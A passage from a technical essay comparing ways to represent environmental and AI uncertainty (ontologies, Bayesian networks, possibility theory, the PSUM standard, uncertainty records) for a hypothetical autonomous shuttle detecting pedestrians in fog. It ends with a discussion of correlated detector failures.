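| SupportedClaim ⊑ ∀appliesIn.ValidatedScene | A claim about the detector has support only if every scene it applies to is a validated one. |

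Here ≡ means two classes are the same, ⊑ means the first lies inside the second, ⊓ means "and", and ¬ means "not". ∃ requires at least one related item to be of the stated kind, and ∀ requires all of them to be. The second axiom records the engineers' judgement that five tests in fog don't amount to a validation.

Suppose the shuttle now measures a visibility of 100 m. Its software adds the facts that scene 1 is a scene, that its visibility is 100 m, and that the claim "the detector finds 98% of pedestrians" applies in scene 1. The conclusion follows in three steps:

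1. Since 100 m is below 244 m, scene 1 has severe fog.
2. Scene 1 is therefore not a validated scene.
3. If the claim had support, scene 1 would have to be a validated scene. That contradicts step 2, so the claim has no support in scene 1.

The detector might still find 98% of pedestrians in this fog. The derivation shows only that the clear-air tests are no evidence that it does.

*Formal Approach to Information Uncertainty Modelling and Domain Adequacy in DIS Ontologies* (Alomair, 2025) lists the standard tasks of a reasoner, the program that makes such deductions. One is to decide whether an individual belongs to a class, as in step 1. Another is to decide whether one class always lies inside another, for example whether all fog with a visibility below 60 m counts as severe. A third is to check consistency. If the safety argument still lists the 98% claim as supported in scene 1, the reasoner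 reports a contradiction, and someone has to correct either the argument or the facts.

Description logic treats anything that nobody has stated as unknown, not as false. If the engineers forget the second axiom, the reasoner can't derive either that the claim has support or that it lacks support. A shuttle that stops only when the reasoner proves a claim unsupported would therefore drive on. Engineers can avoid this by requiring proof that the claim has support. They can also state that every validated scene has a visibility of at least 1,610 m, which rules out all fog, including kinds that nobody listed.

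### From a hazard to measurable conditions

In 2025, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance of the German research institute fortiss published a safety ontology that includes a method for deciding which conditions belong in it. Their example is automated valet parking, where a learned object detector triggers the emergency brake. The safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian unless the car is standing still.

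The method starts with a graph of what the car must be able to do. For instance, planning a path depends on detecting obstacles, which in turn depends on the weather, lighting, sun angle and layout of the place. These broad conditions become classes in the ontology. Their names follow OpenODD, a vocabulary for operational design domains from the standards body ASAM.

"Weather" is too broad to measure, so the next step starts with a hazard, such as a failure to detect an object. Engineers list the events that can lead to the hazard or follow from it, and arrange them in a fault tree. An algorithm works down the tree from the hazard. When it reaches an event with no further causes, the engineers attach the operating conditions that affect that event. These conditions become the ODD attributes.

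| Event | Conditions attached to it |
|---|---|
| An object is present | Open or closed car park, drivers, pedestrians |
| The detector detects the object | Rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle, speed, curves and slopes |
| The car brakes | Wet, snowy or gravelly surface, speed |
| The car collides with something ahead | Drivers, pedestrians, speed |

Each attribute then has a recorded reason for being in the ODD. Fog is included because it can prevent detection, and a wet surface because it affects braking. An engineer who wants to remove an attribute can see which part of the accident analysis depends on it.

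The attributes also need boundaries. Fog has five levels, separated at visibilities of 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 m, based on an industry guide. A visibility of 100 m falls in level 4, and the shuttle's "severe fog" covers levels 4 and 5.

Engineers can refine the boundaries with a decision tree trained on simulation runs to identify the combinations of conditions the car handles safely. In the published example, two of the resulting rules contradict each other. Under the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts the car outside its ODD at any speed above about 44 km/h, while the other puts it inside the ODD above about 57 km/h if there is little rain. The first rule was probably meant to apply only up to about 57 km/h. If engineers entered both rules in the ontology and declared that no scene can be both inside and outside the ODD, a consistency check on a scene at 60 km/h that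 met the other conditions would detect the contradiction.

### From fog to the safety argument

The fortiss ontology has 48 numbered axioms, most of which fix what kinds of things a relation can connect. For example,

⊤ ⊑ ∀hasOperCond.OddAttribute

means that whatever appears as an operating condition must be an ODD attribute (⊤ is the class of everything). Individually, such axioms are weak, but the relations they govern form a chain from the weather to the safety claim:

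- Fog has the attribute "severity level 4".
- The event "detection of the object" has this attribute as an operating condition.
- That event can trigger the hazard "failure to detect an object".
- A top-level goal of the safety argument relates to the hazard.
- Other goals support the top-level goal, and pieces of evidence support those.
- Each piece of evidence has a link to a node in a Bayesian network that holds the confidence in it.

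An engineer can query this chain to find every safety goal that severe fog affects, or every weather condition that affects a given goal. A spreadsheet of error rates supports neither search unless someone maintains the links by hand.

However, the relations alone do not classify a measurement. In the paper's example for heavy rain, the limit "≥ 0.77" cm per hour is a named item in the class of constraints. A reasoner can look up that item but has no axiom for deriving that 0.9 exceeds the limit, so a query or another program has to make the comparison. The shuttle's first axiom, by contrast, includes the comparison in the definition of severe fog.

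### Computing a confidence value in operation

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance turn the events in the fault tree into nodes and build three Bayesian networks, each extending the previous one. The first rates the training data for the present conditions, the second adds the detector's dropout spread, and the third adds the adequacy of the tests. The same nodes therefore represent both environmental and AI uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that confidence in the model in level 4 fog is 0.6 if the training data cover such fog well and 0.3 if they don't, and that the engineers estimate a 40% chance of good coverage. When the car measures a visibility of 100 m, its software enters "level 4" in the network, and the confidence becomes 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. A high dropout spread could lower it further. The ontology's links then show which piece of evidence the 0.42 belongs to and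 which goals depend on it.

This value is not the probability that the path is clear, so the safety reasoner can't use it in the expected-harm formula. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also propose the variance as a measure of uncertainty. For a node with only two values, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the confidence, so it gives no information beyond the confidence.

The logic only describes the network, and a separate library, PyAgrum, does the probabilistic inference. Engineers edit the ontology in Protégé, and the GraphDB database answers queries and checks consistency. Under the axioms, a node has a table and depends on other nodes, but the probabilities in a table's row don't have to add up to one. A table that gives a 90% chance of good detection in dense fog would also pass the consistency check. The ontology therefore makes the numbers easier to find and question, but they need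 the same evidence as in any other Bayesian network.

The demonstration extended a valet-parking scene in the CARLA simulator. A script changed the weather while a car with a camera and lidar drove, and the network turned the weather, road type and speed into a confidence value. This showed that the parts work together in a running simulation. The paper reports no measured comparison with other methods, such as dropout alone or a simple rule that ends the service in fog. It also gives no collision rates and doesn't check whether the detector fails more often when confidence is low. All the inputs it names for the demonstration are environmental, so it is unclear whether the dropout spread affected the displayed value.

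### Putting uncertainty inside the logic

An alternative is to extend the logic so that its own statements can be uncertain. Ordinary axioms allow no exceptions, and Wiesbrock points out that they can't even express that summer is warmer than winter, since some summer days are cold. Alomair distinguishes uncertainty caused by imperfect information, such as incomplete or contradictory facts, from uncertainty about whether an ontology suits its domain. For the first kind, she lists six families of methods, including probability theory, possibility theory, belief functions and fuzzy logic.

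Probabilistic ontologies add a Bayesian network to the ontology language. PR-OWL, an early and influential example by Paulo Costa and Kathryn Laskey, is based on multi-entity Bayesian networks. An ordinary Bayesian network has a fixed list of nodes, but the number of pedestrians in a car park varies. A multi-entity network therefore consists of templates. One template might make a camera's detection of a person depend on the fog and on whether something hides that person. For a scene with two cameras and three people, the program creates six detection nodes from this template and connects them all to the same fog node. It then calculates probabilities as in any other Bayesian network.

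The classes and probabilities are then expressed in the same language, so a statement about people in general can include the probability of missing them. However, every template needs its own table of conditional probabilities.

Alomair uses possibility theory, which needs less precise inputs. It measures how possible a statement is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the necessity of a statement is one minus the possibility of its opposite:

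N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Necessity and possibility correspond to belief and plausibility in the special case where the sets with mass are nested. In possibilistic logic, each formula has a weight that is a lower bound on its necessity, and a conclusion gets the lowest weight among the formulas used to derive it.

For the shuttle, suppose "visibility is below 244 m" has a weight of 0.9 because the fog sensor is fairly reliable. "The detector is not validated in severe fog" has a weight of 1. The engineers are less sure that a claim needs validation in every scene, so that statement has a weight of 0.6. The conclusion that the claim has no support then has a weight of 0.6, the lowest of the three. If all three statements had a weight of 0.9, the conclusion would also have a weight of 0.9. Multiplying three independent probabilities of 0.9 would instead give 0.73.

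Unlike the fortiss axioms, weighted formulas let engineers record doubt about the general statements. But the weights mainly rank the statements by certainty. A weight of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance, so engineers can't use it in the expected-harm formula either, and two engineers could reasonably choose different weights for the same degree of doubt. Alomair's extension also belongs to the Domain Information System, a framework that builds an ontology directly from a dataset, so engineers who already have an OWL ontology would have to translate it first.

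### A probability for each part of the ODD

Wiesbrock's proposal of September 2026 uses the ontology only to divide the ODD into classes, and attaches a probability to each class. The result is a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON. For example, combining five levels of fog with whether the path contains a person gives ten classes. Every situation in the car park belongs to exactly one class, so the ten probabilities add up to one.

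His main example is obstacle detection for trains. The ontology describes a track as a list of sections, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. High-speed lines have gentler curves than regional ones, so the curvature probabilities depend on the type of line. He describes signals by type, state and position, and the model also covers weather, roads and other traffic. His method of computing the Bayesian network requires the ontology's graph to be one or more trees.

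The classes are meant for testing. A tester draws them at random according to their probabilities, then creates a concrete test for each one drawn. If people cross the car park as often in fog as in clear air, a representative set of 1,005 tests with pedestrians would include about 201 in fog, but the shuttle's engineers ran only five in fog.

Because the test set is representative, testers can use ordinary statistics to decide when to stop. In the simplest case, each test either passes or fails. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of passing n tests in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

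AI uncertainty helps determine how finely the tester divides the ODD into classes. Wiesbrock would keep splitting a class until the system is about equally likely to fail in every situation within it. Level 4 fog, for example, covers visibility from 60 to 244 m. If the detector finds 95% of pedestrians when visibility is 240 m but only 60% when it is 70 m, the level is too broad, even if it makes sense meteorologically.

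Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly carry out this refinement systematically with realistic resources, but argues that even a rough statistical model is better than none. He cites his group's earlier experiments, in which rough models gave better results than choosing combinations of conditions without regard to their frequency. A PEON has a narrower scope than a possibilistic ontology because its probabilities describe how often situations occur and cannot express doubt about whether an axiom is true.

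### The trouble with sharp boundaries

With the limit at 244 m, the 98% claim is unsupported at a visibility of 243 m but could be supported at 245 m, though no camera's performance changes that abruptly. The measurement may also be wrong. If the fog sensor can be off by 10%, a reading of 250 m could mean a true visibility anywhere from 225 to 275 m, which covers two levels.

A related problem is that categories can be too broad to guide a decision. *Towards Developing an Ontology for Safety of Navigation Sensors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alharbi and Karimi) describes an ontology with 71 classes, 635 axioms and ten rules for inferring when decisions are doubtful. One rule marks decisions in 11 navigation tasks as "Uncertain" whenever the road is slippery or there is snow, fog or rain. Drizzle and a blizzard get the same label, even for route planning. The ontology gave plausible labels in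 three test scenarios, but a safety reasoner can't use "Uncertain" to choose between slowing down and stopping.

Turning learned patterns into rules can even remove uncertainty that engineers had measured. In *Coupling Machine Learning with Ontology for Robotics Applications*, Zaki converted the branches of a decision tree into ontology rules. The tree had correctly identified 67% of the glass samples in an experiment. In one branch, 12 of 13 training samples were containers, but the rule made from that branch classifies a sample as a container without recording that proportion.

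Engineers can soften the boundaries in several ways. They can keep the whole range of a measurement and use the worst fog level it overlaps, so the shuttle would treat a reading of 250 m as level 4. They can also enter a probability for each fog level in the Bayesian network instead of a single level. With fuzzy logic, a visibility of 250 m could count as severe fog to a degree of 0.9. Fuzzy logic suits a vague word like "severe", but it doesn't correct a faulty sensor.

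Another argument for sharp boundaries is that safety decisions often need them. The operator must end the service at some definite visibility, just as a road must have a definite speed limit. A limit of 244 m is arbitrary, but everyone can see it, test it and change it. This argument is stronger for the edge of the ODD than for the detector's error rate, because an engineer can measure the error rate at 250 m instead of taking it from a category.

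### Upkeep and speed

Every new sensor, road type or version of the detector may require new axioms. Manas and Paschke (2025), in *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*, name manual work as a main limitation of ontologies for driving. They also find that ontologies with fixed rules work well in structured places such as intersections but poorly in unforeseen situations. Even ten rules are hard to keep consistent. Alharbi and Karimi label the car's decisions about its location in a tunnel "Faulty" in their text, but "Uncertain" in their summary table and test scenario.

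Standard vocabularies can reduce the work. Manas and Paschke point to ASAM's OpenXOntology, which has reusable definitions for roads and traffic, and to early attempts to have large language models draft parts of the knowledge. A consistency check would catch some mistakes in a draft, but not a false statement that fits with the others. If a language model wrote 24.4 m instead of 244 m as the limit for severe fog, the shuttle's ontology would remain consistent, but the 100 m scene would no longer count as severe. Alomair therefore adds to the logical checks a tool that compares statistically defined concepts with real datasets.

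Reasoning can also take too long. In Zaki's measurements, the reasoner took about 2 seconds on a robot's ontology of 0.343 MB and 30 seconds on one of 4 MB. He calls the growth almost linear, although 12 times the size took 15 times as long. At 5 m/s, the shuttle needs only 6.7 m to stop but covers 10 m in 2 seconds and 150 m in 30 seconds, so a reasoner this slow can't decide when to brake for a pedestrian.

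The reasoner can check in the background whether the claim still holds while a faster program handles the braking, because fog usually forms over minutes and the evidence about the detector changes only when engineers add tests or install a new version. Engineers can also run the reasoner before the vehicle leaves the depot. The fortiss levels make 1,350 combinations of conditions, which would take a computer 45 minutes to work through at 2 seconds each, or a little over 11 hours at 30 seconds each. The vehicle would then only have to look up the answer in a table, which the engineers would need to recompute whenever the axioms or the evidence changed.

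## The pluralist view: one record, several kinds of uncertainty

The shuttle's engineers have different kinds and amounts of evidence about its uncertainties. They have a winter of weather records for fog, five tests of the detector in fog, and 99 measured distance errors in clear air. They have never tested the detector with low sun shining into the camera. A probability suits the fog, an opinion shows how few tests support the detection rate, and an interval describes the distance error without assuming a particular distribution. No form suits the low sun, because any number an engineer gave for it would be made up.

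On the pluralist view, these uncertainties should be recorded in a common format without being forced into a single calculus. Every entry has the same fields, such as the source of the uncertainty, the available evidence and when the entry stops applying, but the value can take whatever form suits the evidence. A weather service that reports probabilities and a detector supplier that reports test counts can then fill in the same record without agreeing on a theory of uncertainty. The low sun can go in as "not tested", and the safety reasoner can respond by slowing down. Keeping each value in its original form avoids losing information to an early conversion, and the engineers can still convert an entry later, when they know what question they need to answer.

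### The PSUM standard

The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that publishes standards for software and systems engineering, has produced a general format for such records, *Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling (PSUM)* (2024). PSUM is a metamodel, meaning it defines what kinds of entries a model can contain and how they connect. OMG gives June 2025 as PSUM's adoption date.

PSUM is organized around beliefs. A belief agent, which can be a person, an organization or a machine, holds a belief and expresses it in a belief statement. For the shuttle, the agent could be the test team and the statement "the detector finds pedestrians in fog". An uncertainty attaches to a topic in the statement, here the detection rate. The designer can then describe that uncertainty in several ways:

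- The indeterminacy source is the reason the information is lacking. It can be insufficient resolution, missing information or non-determinism. Having only five tests is a case of missing information.
- The nature is aleatory or epistemic, and a separate field states whether more information could remove the uncertainty fully, partly or not at all.
- The effect is what could follow, such as a missed pedestrian, and it can itself be another uncertainty.
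- The evidence supports the belief, and the duration states how long the belief is valid.
- The degree measures how strong the belief or the uncertainty is. It can be a probability, a fuzzy value, a subjective-logic opinion or a position on a scale.

PSUM is pluralist because it allows the degree to be expressed in different forms. It also keeps earlier values when the degree changes. In a smart home example, the probability that a monitoring function fails to switch on changes from 10% to 2%, and the record keeps both values.

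A program can check some entries against rules. For instance, a belief can't be part of its own basis, and an aleatory uncertainty must be irreducible. The standard's example of two car sensors breaks the second rule because it labels their imprecision aleatory but partially reducible. It also classifies the imprecision as "measurement uncertainty", which isn't one of the five kinds that PSUM defines. Both errors are in a non-binding annex, but they suggest that even experts find it hard to fill in the fields consistently.

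*Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (Zhang, Li and Yue, 2026) adds PSUM to SysML v2, a language engineers use to describe a system's parts and behaviour. In its adaptive cruise control example, the radar is an indeterminacy source with two alternatives, blocked and not blocked. If the radar is clear, the controller receives a signal and makes a decision. If the radar is blocked, the controller keeps waiting, and the model attaches a high-impact collision risk to that outcome. The belief about this behaviour is valid for 30 days. An engineer can trace the links from the radar to the collision risk, or from the risk back to its causes.

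Zhang, Li and Yue applied the method to seven case studies and marked 115 uncertain elements and 91 indeterminacy sources. Of the sources, 87 were non-determinism and only two were missing information, so the studies give little evidence of how well the method handles learned components with too few tests. The links show which uncertainties affect which outcomes, but not how likely each outcome is. The researchers say that the method's value for analysing how uncertainty spreads still needs empirical confirmation.

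### Records for vehicles and robots

PSUM has no fields for the parts of a vehicle. Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying uncertainty representation*, reviewed 17 works, including PSUM, and found nine definitions of an uncertainty's "location" alone, which together listed 26 possible locations. They merged these into one list of ten. Their model builds on PSUM and requires the designer to state the type of component (physical, cyber, a platform that connects the two, or a model such as a neural network) and whether it acts autonomously. It also separates an uncertainty's source from its location. If dust on a lens spoils an image, the uncertainty's source is outside the vehicle, but its location is the object classifier's input.

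The automotive case has three entries. Noise in the camera's images is aleatory and low-risk. Errors by the object classifier are medium-risk. They are epistemic because better training data could reduce them. Poor images caused by dust or a blocked view are also epistemic, because moving the camera could help. The second entry describes AI uncertainty and the third describes largely environmental uncertainty, but both fit the same format.

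Mäkelburg and colleagues rate the classifier's risk as only medium because another component combines its output with that of other sensors. They would rate it higher if the system relied on the classifier alone to identify what is on the road. An engineer who removes a sensor therefore has to revise entries for components that haven't changed.

The model also calculates a numerical risk score by multiplying a probability by a severity from 1 to 10 and scaling the result to a maximum of 100. For a probability of 0.05 and a severity of 8, the paper gives 40, but the formula gives 4. Even a correct score loses information, because a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 1 would also give 4. The paper leaves methods for quantifying uncertainties and working out how they spread between components to future work.

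Simula's *UncerTax* classifies uncertainties in robots that adapt their own behaviour. Its 13 dimensions include the stage of development at which an uncertainty arises, whether it stays isolated or cascades, and its ethical implications. It classifies sensor noise as aleatoric, short-term, moderate in risk and isolated, and uncertainty from machine-learning components as epistemic, long-term, high in risk and cascading. All the values are categories, so the taxonomy works as a checklist but can't supply numbers for a calculation. Some entries also use values that the definitions don't include, such as "medium" for whether an uncertainty cascades. The published entries omit the dimension that covers how to deal with the uncertainty.

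### Criteria for choosing a method

The Uncertainty Representation and Reasoning Evaluation Framework (URREF) is for judging methods, not for recording individual uncertainties. It comes from a working group on information fusion, the combination of information from several sources. Costa's *URREF ontology* describes the framework's ontology as high-level guidance for defining evaluation criteria. *URREF*, the paper that presents the framework, separates how well a system handles uncertainty from how well it performs overall. For example, a shuttle that handles fog poorly could still have a perfect record after a sunny month.

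URREF requires designers to state what they expect from a method before they choose it. *Assessing uncertainty handling representations of HLIF systems with URREF* counts 26 criteria. *Dissecting uncertainty handling techniques* examines six classical techniques on the task of spotting unusual behaviour at sea, and argues that simplicity and ease of interpretation matter alongside accuracy and speed. In *Uncertainty representation and evaluation for modelling and decision-making in information fusion*, De Villiers, Pavlin and colleagues (2018) list the uncertainties that enter a system during design and routine operation. They consider this step necessary before any such evaluation.

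The shuttle's engineers could use the criteria to explain why they chose an opinion for the detection rate and an interval for the distance, but the criteria don't determine how to use the two together.

### A record that changes during operation

A vehicle's uncertainties change while it drives, so a record that engineers fill in once soon becomes out of date. Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, propose a PSUM record indexed by time. They designed it for systems in which several programs, each built on a large language model, divide up a task. Their example interprets ultrasound scans of the heart. Each uncertainty at time t has the form

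u(t) = ⟨type, scope, O(t), P(t), E(t), c(t), R(t), τ, U↑(t), U↓(t)⟩

Here O is variability that nobody can remove, P is where the information came from, E is the evidence, c is the confidence, R is the risk and τ is the expiry. U↑ lists the uncertainties this one depends on, and U↓ lists those it affects. (They call O "ontological uncertainty", but they mean randomness in the world, not something missing from the model.)

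An uncertainty also moves between six states. The system first detects and characterizes it, then tries to mitigate it. Suppose a newborn's scan lacks blood-flow measurements, and the system suggests a heart defect with a belief of 0.72. It can ask for the missing measurements, and if they show whether the defect is present, the uncertainty is resolved. If the risk stays high, the system escalates the case to a cardiologist. The sixth state, "expired", means that someone has made a decision despite the remaining uncertainty. The record links the decision to that uncertainty so that others can trace the decision later.

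New evidence e changes the record through u(t+1) = f(u(t), e), but the paper doesn't specify f. The record can therefore store the 0.72, but there is no rule for how a second scan should change it. The paper also leaves the thresholds for escalating or resolving a case to each system's policy. The abstract claims better reliability and easier diagnosis of faults, but the paper supports this with illustrations rather than measured comparisons.

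### The shuttle's record

Four of the shuttle's uncertainties could have the following entries.

| Field | Fog | Detection in fog | Distance error | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Changing weather | Too few tests | Errors in the detector's estimate | No tests |
| Scope | Whole car park | Current detector | Current detector | Current detector |
| Form | Probability of 0.2 | Opinion (0.57, 0.14, 0.29), base rate 0.5 | 95% interval of ±1.2 m | None |
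| Evidence | One winter of weather records | 4 of 5 pedestrians found | 99 measured errors | None |
| Valid when | There is no fog reading | There is fog | The air is clear and the detector has found someone | The sun shines into the camera |
| Expires | At the end of the season | At the next detector update | At the next detector update | When engineers have run tests |

Suppose fog forms during the drive and a sensor detects it. The reading replaces the probability of 0.2, and the distance interval no longer applies because it is valid only in clear air. The safety reasoner then has no bound on the distance to anyone ahead, so it stops the shuttle. It can decide this from the validity conditions alone, without combining any numbers.

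The expiry field handles software updates similarly. Once the engineers install a new detector, the old detection rate and distance interval expire, so the shuttle can't keep using them by accident. The ontology could derive the same result with the right axioms, but here a program only needs to compare version numbers.

### What conversions lose

A safety reasoner that needs all entries in a single form has to convert them. Suppose the engineers know that the distance error has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.6 m. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.6 ≈ 1.2 m either side of zero.

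The interval no longer shows how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the detector reports someone 10 m away, and its next report will arrive in 0.2 seconds. The shuttle covers 1 m in that time and then needs 6.7 m to stop, so waiting is safe only if the person's true distance is now at least 7.7 m. Under the normal distribution, the chance that the person is closer than that is about one in 16,000. The 95% interval excludes distances below 7.7 m, but up to 5% of cases lie outside the interval, and all of them could be below 7.7 m. The interval therefore shows only that the chance of danger is between 0 and 5%.

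If the operator accepts a one-in-1,000 risk for waiting, the shuttle can wait under the normal distribution but not under the probability range from the interval. A set-based check would also allow it to wait, because no distance in the set is dangerous. The shuttle would therefore wait if the safety reasoner treated the interval as a set, but brake if the reasoner treated the same interval as a limit on probability.

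The one-in-16,000 figure, however, depends on the far tail of the normal distribution, and 99 measured errors are too few to confirm that tail. If the engineers assumed a normal distribution only because it was convenient, the interval has the advantage of leaving out a claim they had no evidence for.

Published conversions can also be ambiguous about what a range means. In the SysML case on fuel economy, Zhang and colleagues replace an exact wheel diameter of 33 inches with a range of 32.505 to 33.495 inches, based on a measurement error of 1.5%. They don't state in the model how often a wheel could fall outside the range, so one engineer could read it as a firm limit and another as a typical spread.

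Converting an opinion to a single probability can also change a decision. With a base rate of 0.5, the fog opinion (0.57, 0.14, 0.29) and the opinion (0.71, 0.29, 0) both give a probability of 0.71, but the second has no uncertainty, as if the engineers had run an unlimited number of tests. It is impossible to tell from the 0.71 alone which opinion it came from.

Suppose there is no fog reading and the report is empty. Under the first opinion, the range for the chance of a pedestrian includes the 0.5% threshold, so a cautious safety reasoner stops the shuttle. The second opinion gives a single value of 0.40%, which is below the threshold, so the shuttle drives on.

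Engineers can avoid much of this loss by storing the evidence itself. From "4 found, 1 missed", they can calculate an opinion, a second-order distribution or a simple rate, none of which they could calculate from the 0.71 alone.

### Who combines the entries?

The main objection is that a safety reasoner still has to combine a probability, an opinion and an interval before it can decide whether to brake. The other approaches are meant to solve that problem, and a single record may only postpone it.

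PSUM's own example of two sensors supports the objection. One sensor on a car, such as a radar, indicates an obstacle, while another, such as a lidar, indicates an empty lane. OMG adds a third uncertainty, "Inconsistent Information", links it to both beliefs and attaches a severe collision risk. The example doesn't include a rule for deciding whether there is an obstacle, and leaves the countermeasures to languages that others may build on PSUM. The choice of rule matters because, when the shuttle's camera and lidar disagreed about what was ahead, the belief that it was a person ranged from 0 to 0.99 depending on the rule.

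If the safety reasoner braked whenever an entry of this kind appeared, the shuttle would brake for no reason about every 1.5 seconds on an empty path in clear air, assuming ten readings a second and independent errors. The shuttle's camera raises false alarms 2% of the time and the thermal camera 5%, so they would disagree in 6.8% of readings (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05). Recording the conflict is useful, but the safety reasoner still needs a good way to resolve it.

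Pluralists can reply that the best rule depends on the question, so it shouldn't be part of the record. The braking software may need a worst case, while the engineers who maintain the safety argument need to know where more tests would help. Both can use the same entries. For some questions, a simple cautious rule is enough. For example, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if they are related.

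In clear air, the chance of a pedestrian in the path is 0.05. If the belief of 0.978 from the clear-air tests is a reliable lower bound on the detection rate, the detector misses at most 2.2% of pedestrians. The distance interval fails in at most 5% of cases. So at most 7.2% of pedestrians are either missed or reported at a badly wrong distance, and the chance that such a pedestrian is in the path is at most 0.05 × 7.2% = 0.36%. This bound combines a probability, an opinion and an interval without assuming that the errors are independent.

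The result is cautious because it counts every distance error above 1.2 m as dangerous, including errors that would only make the shuttle brake early. It also covers only conditions the engineers have tested. With low sun in the camera, the detector might miss everyone, so the limit rises to 5%, which is the chance that anyone is in the path. If the operator needs a limit below 0.36%, the engineers have to model how the errors are related or collect more evidence. They can see from the record which evidence is limited, but they still need one of the other approaches to do the calculation.

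### The search for a working example

The best answer to the objection would be a vehicle in regular service that kept a single record of environmental and AI uncertainty and drove more safely because of it. Published work comes close in a few places. *Design of a Knowledge-Base Strategy for Capability-Aware Treatment of Uncertainties* presents a design for automated driving that describes each operating state by combining the state of the environment with the vehicle's current ability to perceive, control and act, and attaches models of uncertainty to these states. The design represents environmental and AI uncertainty together, but the paper does not report results from a vehicle in service.

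Insaurralde and Blasch (2018), in *Uncertainty in avionics analytics ontology for decision-making support*, present an ontology that follows URREF and combines uncertainty from operators, navigation sensors and weather forecasts. It supports decisions when drones fly near airports or commercial aircraft. They tested it on recorded position broadcasts from aircraft at Newark airport and reported that "veracity", their measure of how far the information can be trusted, improved by more than 0.75. However, the baseline had no position broadcasts, so the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from how the ontology represents uncertainty.

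The heart-ultrasound system is real too, but its developers don't report whether the record helped doctors make better decisions. None of these works documents a vehicle in service whose safety reasoner uses a mixed record. PSUM may be too new, since OMG adopted it only in 2025, although URREF has been available for much longer. Companies may also use such records without publishing the results. A fair test would give two copies of the same vehicle the same evidence, convert everything to probabilities in advance for one of them, and compare how often each collides or stops for no reason.

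## Must the environment and the model's errors be modelled jointly?

The shuttle's record lists the chance of fog and the detection rate in fog as separate entries. On one view, engineers can estimate environmental and AI uncertainty separately and add up the results. The people who study the car park then don't need access to the detector, the detector's supplier doesn't need to know where the shuttle will drive, and each can revise their figures without waiting for the other. On the opposing view, separate figures are misleading because the environment causes many of the detector's errors.

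Adding the two uncertainties is often legitimate. For example, the 1.2 m bound on the detector's distance error and the 3.25 m a pedestrian can cover while the shuttle stops add up to 4.45 m. The error bound depends on the weather. In fog it is 4 m, which raises the total to 7.25 m, but the two are still combined by adding.

### Two detectors in the same fog

Multiplying separate figures is riskier than adding them. Engineers multiply them to estimate how often a detector and its backup will both fail. Suppose the shuttle has two detectors that each miss 2% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog, and that they fail independently in any given weather.

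| | Chance of the weather | Both miss in that weather | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.8 | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Fog | 0.2 | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 | 0.0080 |
| Total | | | 0.0083 |

An engineer who used only the average miss rates would calculate 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056 for each detector, and 0.056 × 0.056 = 0.0031 for both, or one pedestrian in 320. In fact, one pedestrian in 120 is missed by both detectors, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about 2.7. With three such detectors, the factor would be about 9.

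If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, which vary with the weather, the general rule is

P(both miss) = average of m₁ × average of m₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the detectors tend to do badly in the same conditions. Here it is 0.0052, larger than the product of the averages. If the second detector were a thermal camera that misses 10% of pedestrians in any weather, the covariance would be zero, and multiplying the averages would correctly give 0.0056. If the second detector did worse in clear air than in fog, multiplying would overstate the risk.

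Splitting the weather into clear air and fog may also be too coarse. Suppose half the fog is thin, with a miss rate of 5%, and half is dense, with a miss rate of 35%. The average in fog is still 20%, but the chance that both detectors miss rises from 0.0083 to 0.0128. Engineers who know nothing about how the errors are related can still use 0.056 as an upper limit, because the two detectors can't both miss a pedestrian more often than either one does. Both joint estimates are well below that limit, so joint modelling can justify less caution as well as more.

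Whether this changes what the shuttle does depends on how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to stop needlessly. If both detectors report nobody and a sensor shows fog, the chance of a pedestrian is about 0.26%. Using separate averages and no fog reading gives about 0.02%. Both values are below the shuttle's 0.5% threshold, so it drives on. If hitting a pedestrian were 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the shuttle would stop only if its safety reasoner took the fog into account.

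### Perception in fog, rain and low light

The calculation assumes that detectors get worse together in bad conditions, and simulations in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a 2026 study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggest that they do. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) while five image detectors each gave a confidence that the sign was there. The car needed 25.55 m to stop, so the researchers wanted the average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car was that close to the sign. The first 972 scenarios combined four levels of obstruction with three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles. Another 1,056 added harsher weather and altered signs.

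Fog and low sun had the largest effects among the weather settings. With dense fog, a low sun and an altered sign, the average confidence was about 0.02 at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only 11 to 12 m from the sign. Obstruction was another shared cause. In clear air, with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, the average confidence was still near zero at 25.55 m.

The spread between the five confidences often widened in hard scenes, which could serve as a warning. But it stayed narrow when all five detectors missed the sign. This also happened in a road test, when the researchers drove a car at 25 mph towards a stop sign with a person standing in front of it. All five detectors gave a confidence near zero right up to 19 m from the sign, the distance the car needed to stop. A safety reasoner that treated their agreement as evidence of low AI uncertainty would have been wrong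 because of something in the environment.

The study is limited to one type of object, and its simulator simplifies weather effects. All five detectors were trained on the same image collection, so they may share more weaknesses than a camera and a lidar would. There were only two real drives. The paper also attributes one failure to glare from a sun 10° below the horizon, a setting it elsewhere treats as night. Most importantly for the shared-cause calculation, it doesn't count how often several detectors missed the sign together.

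### Does a confidence value mean the same in rain?

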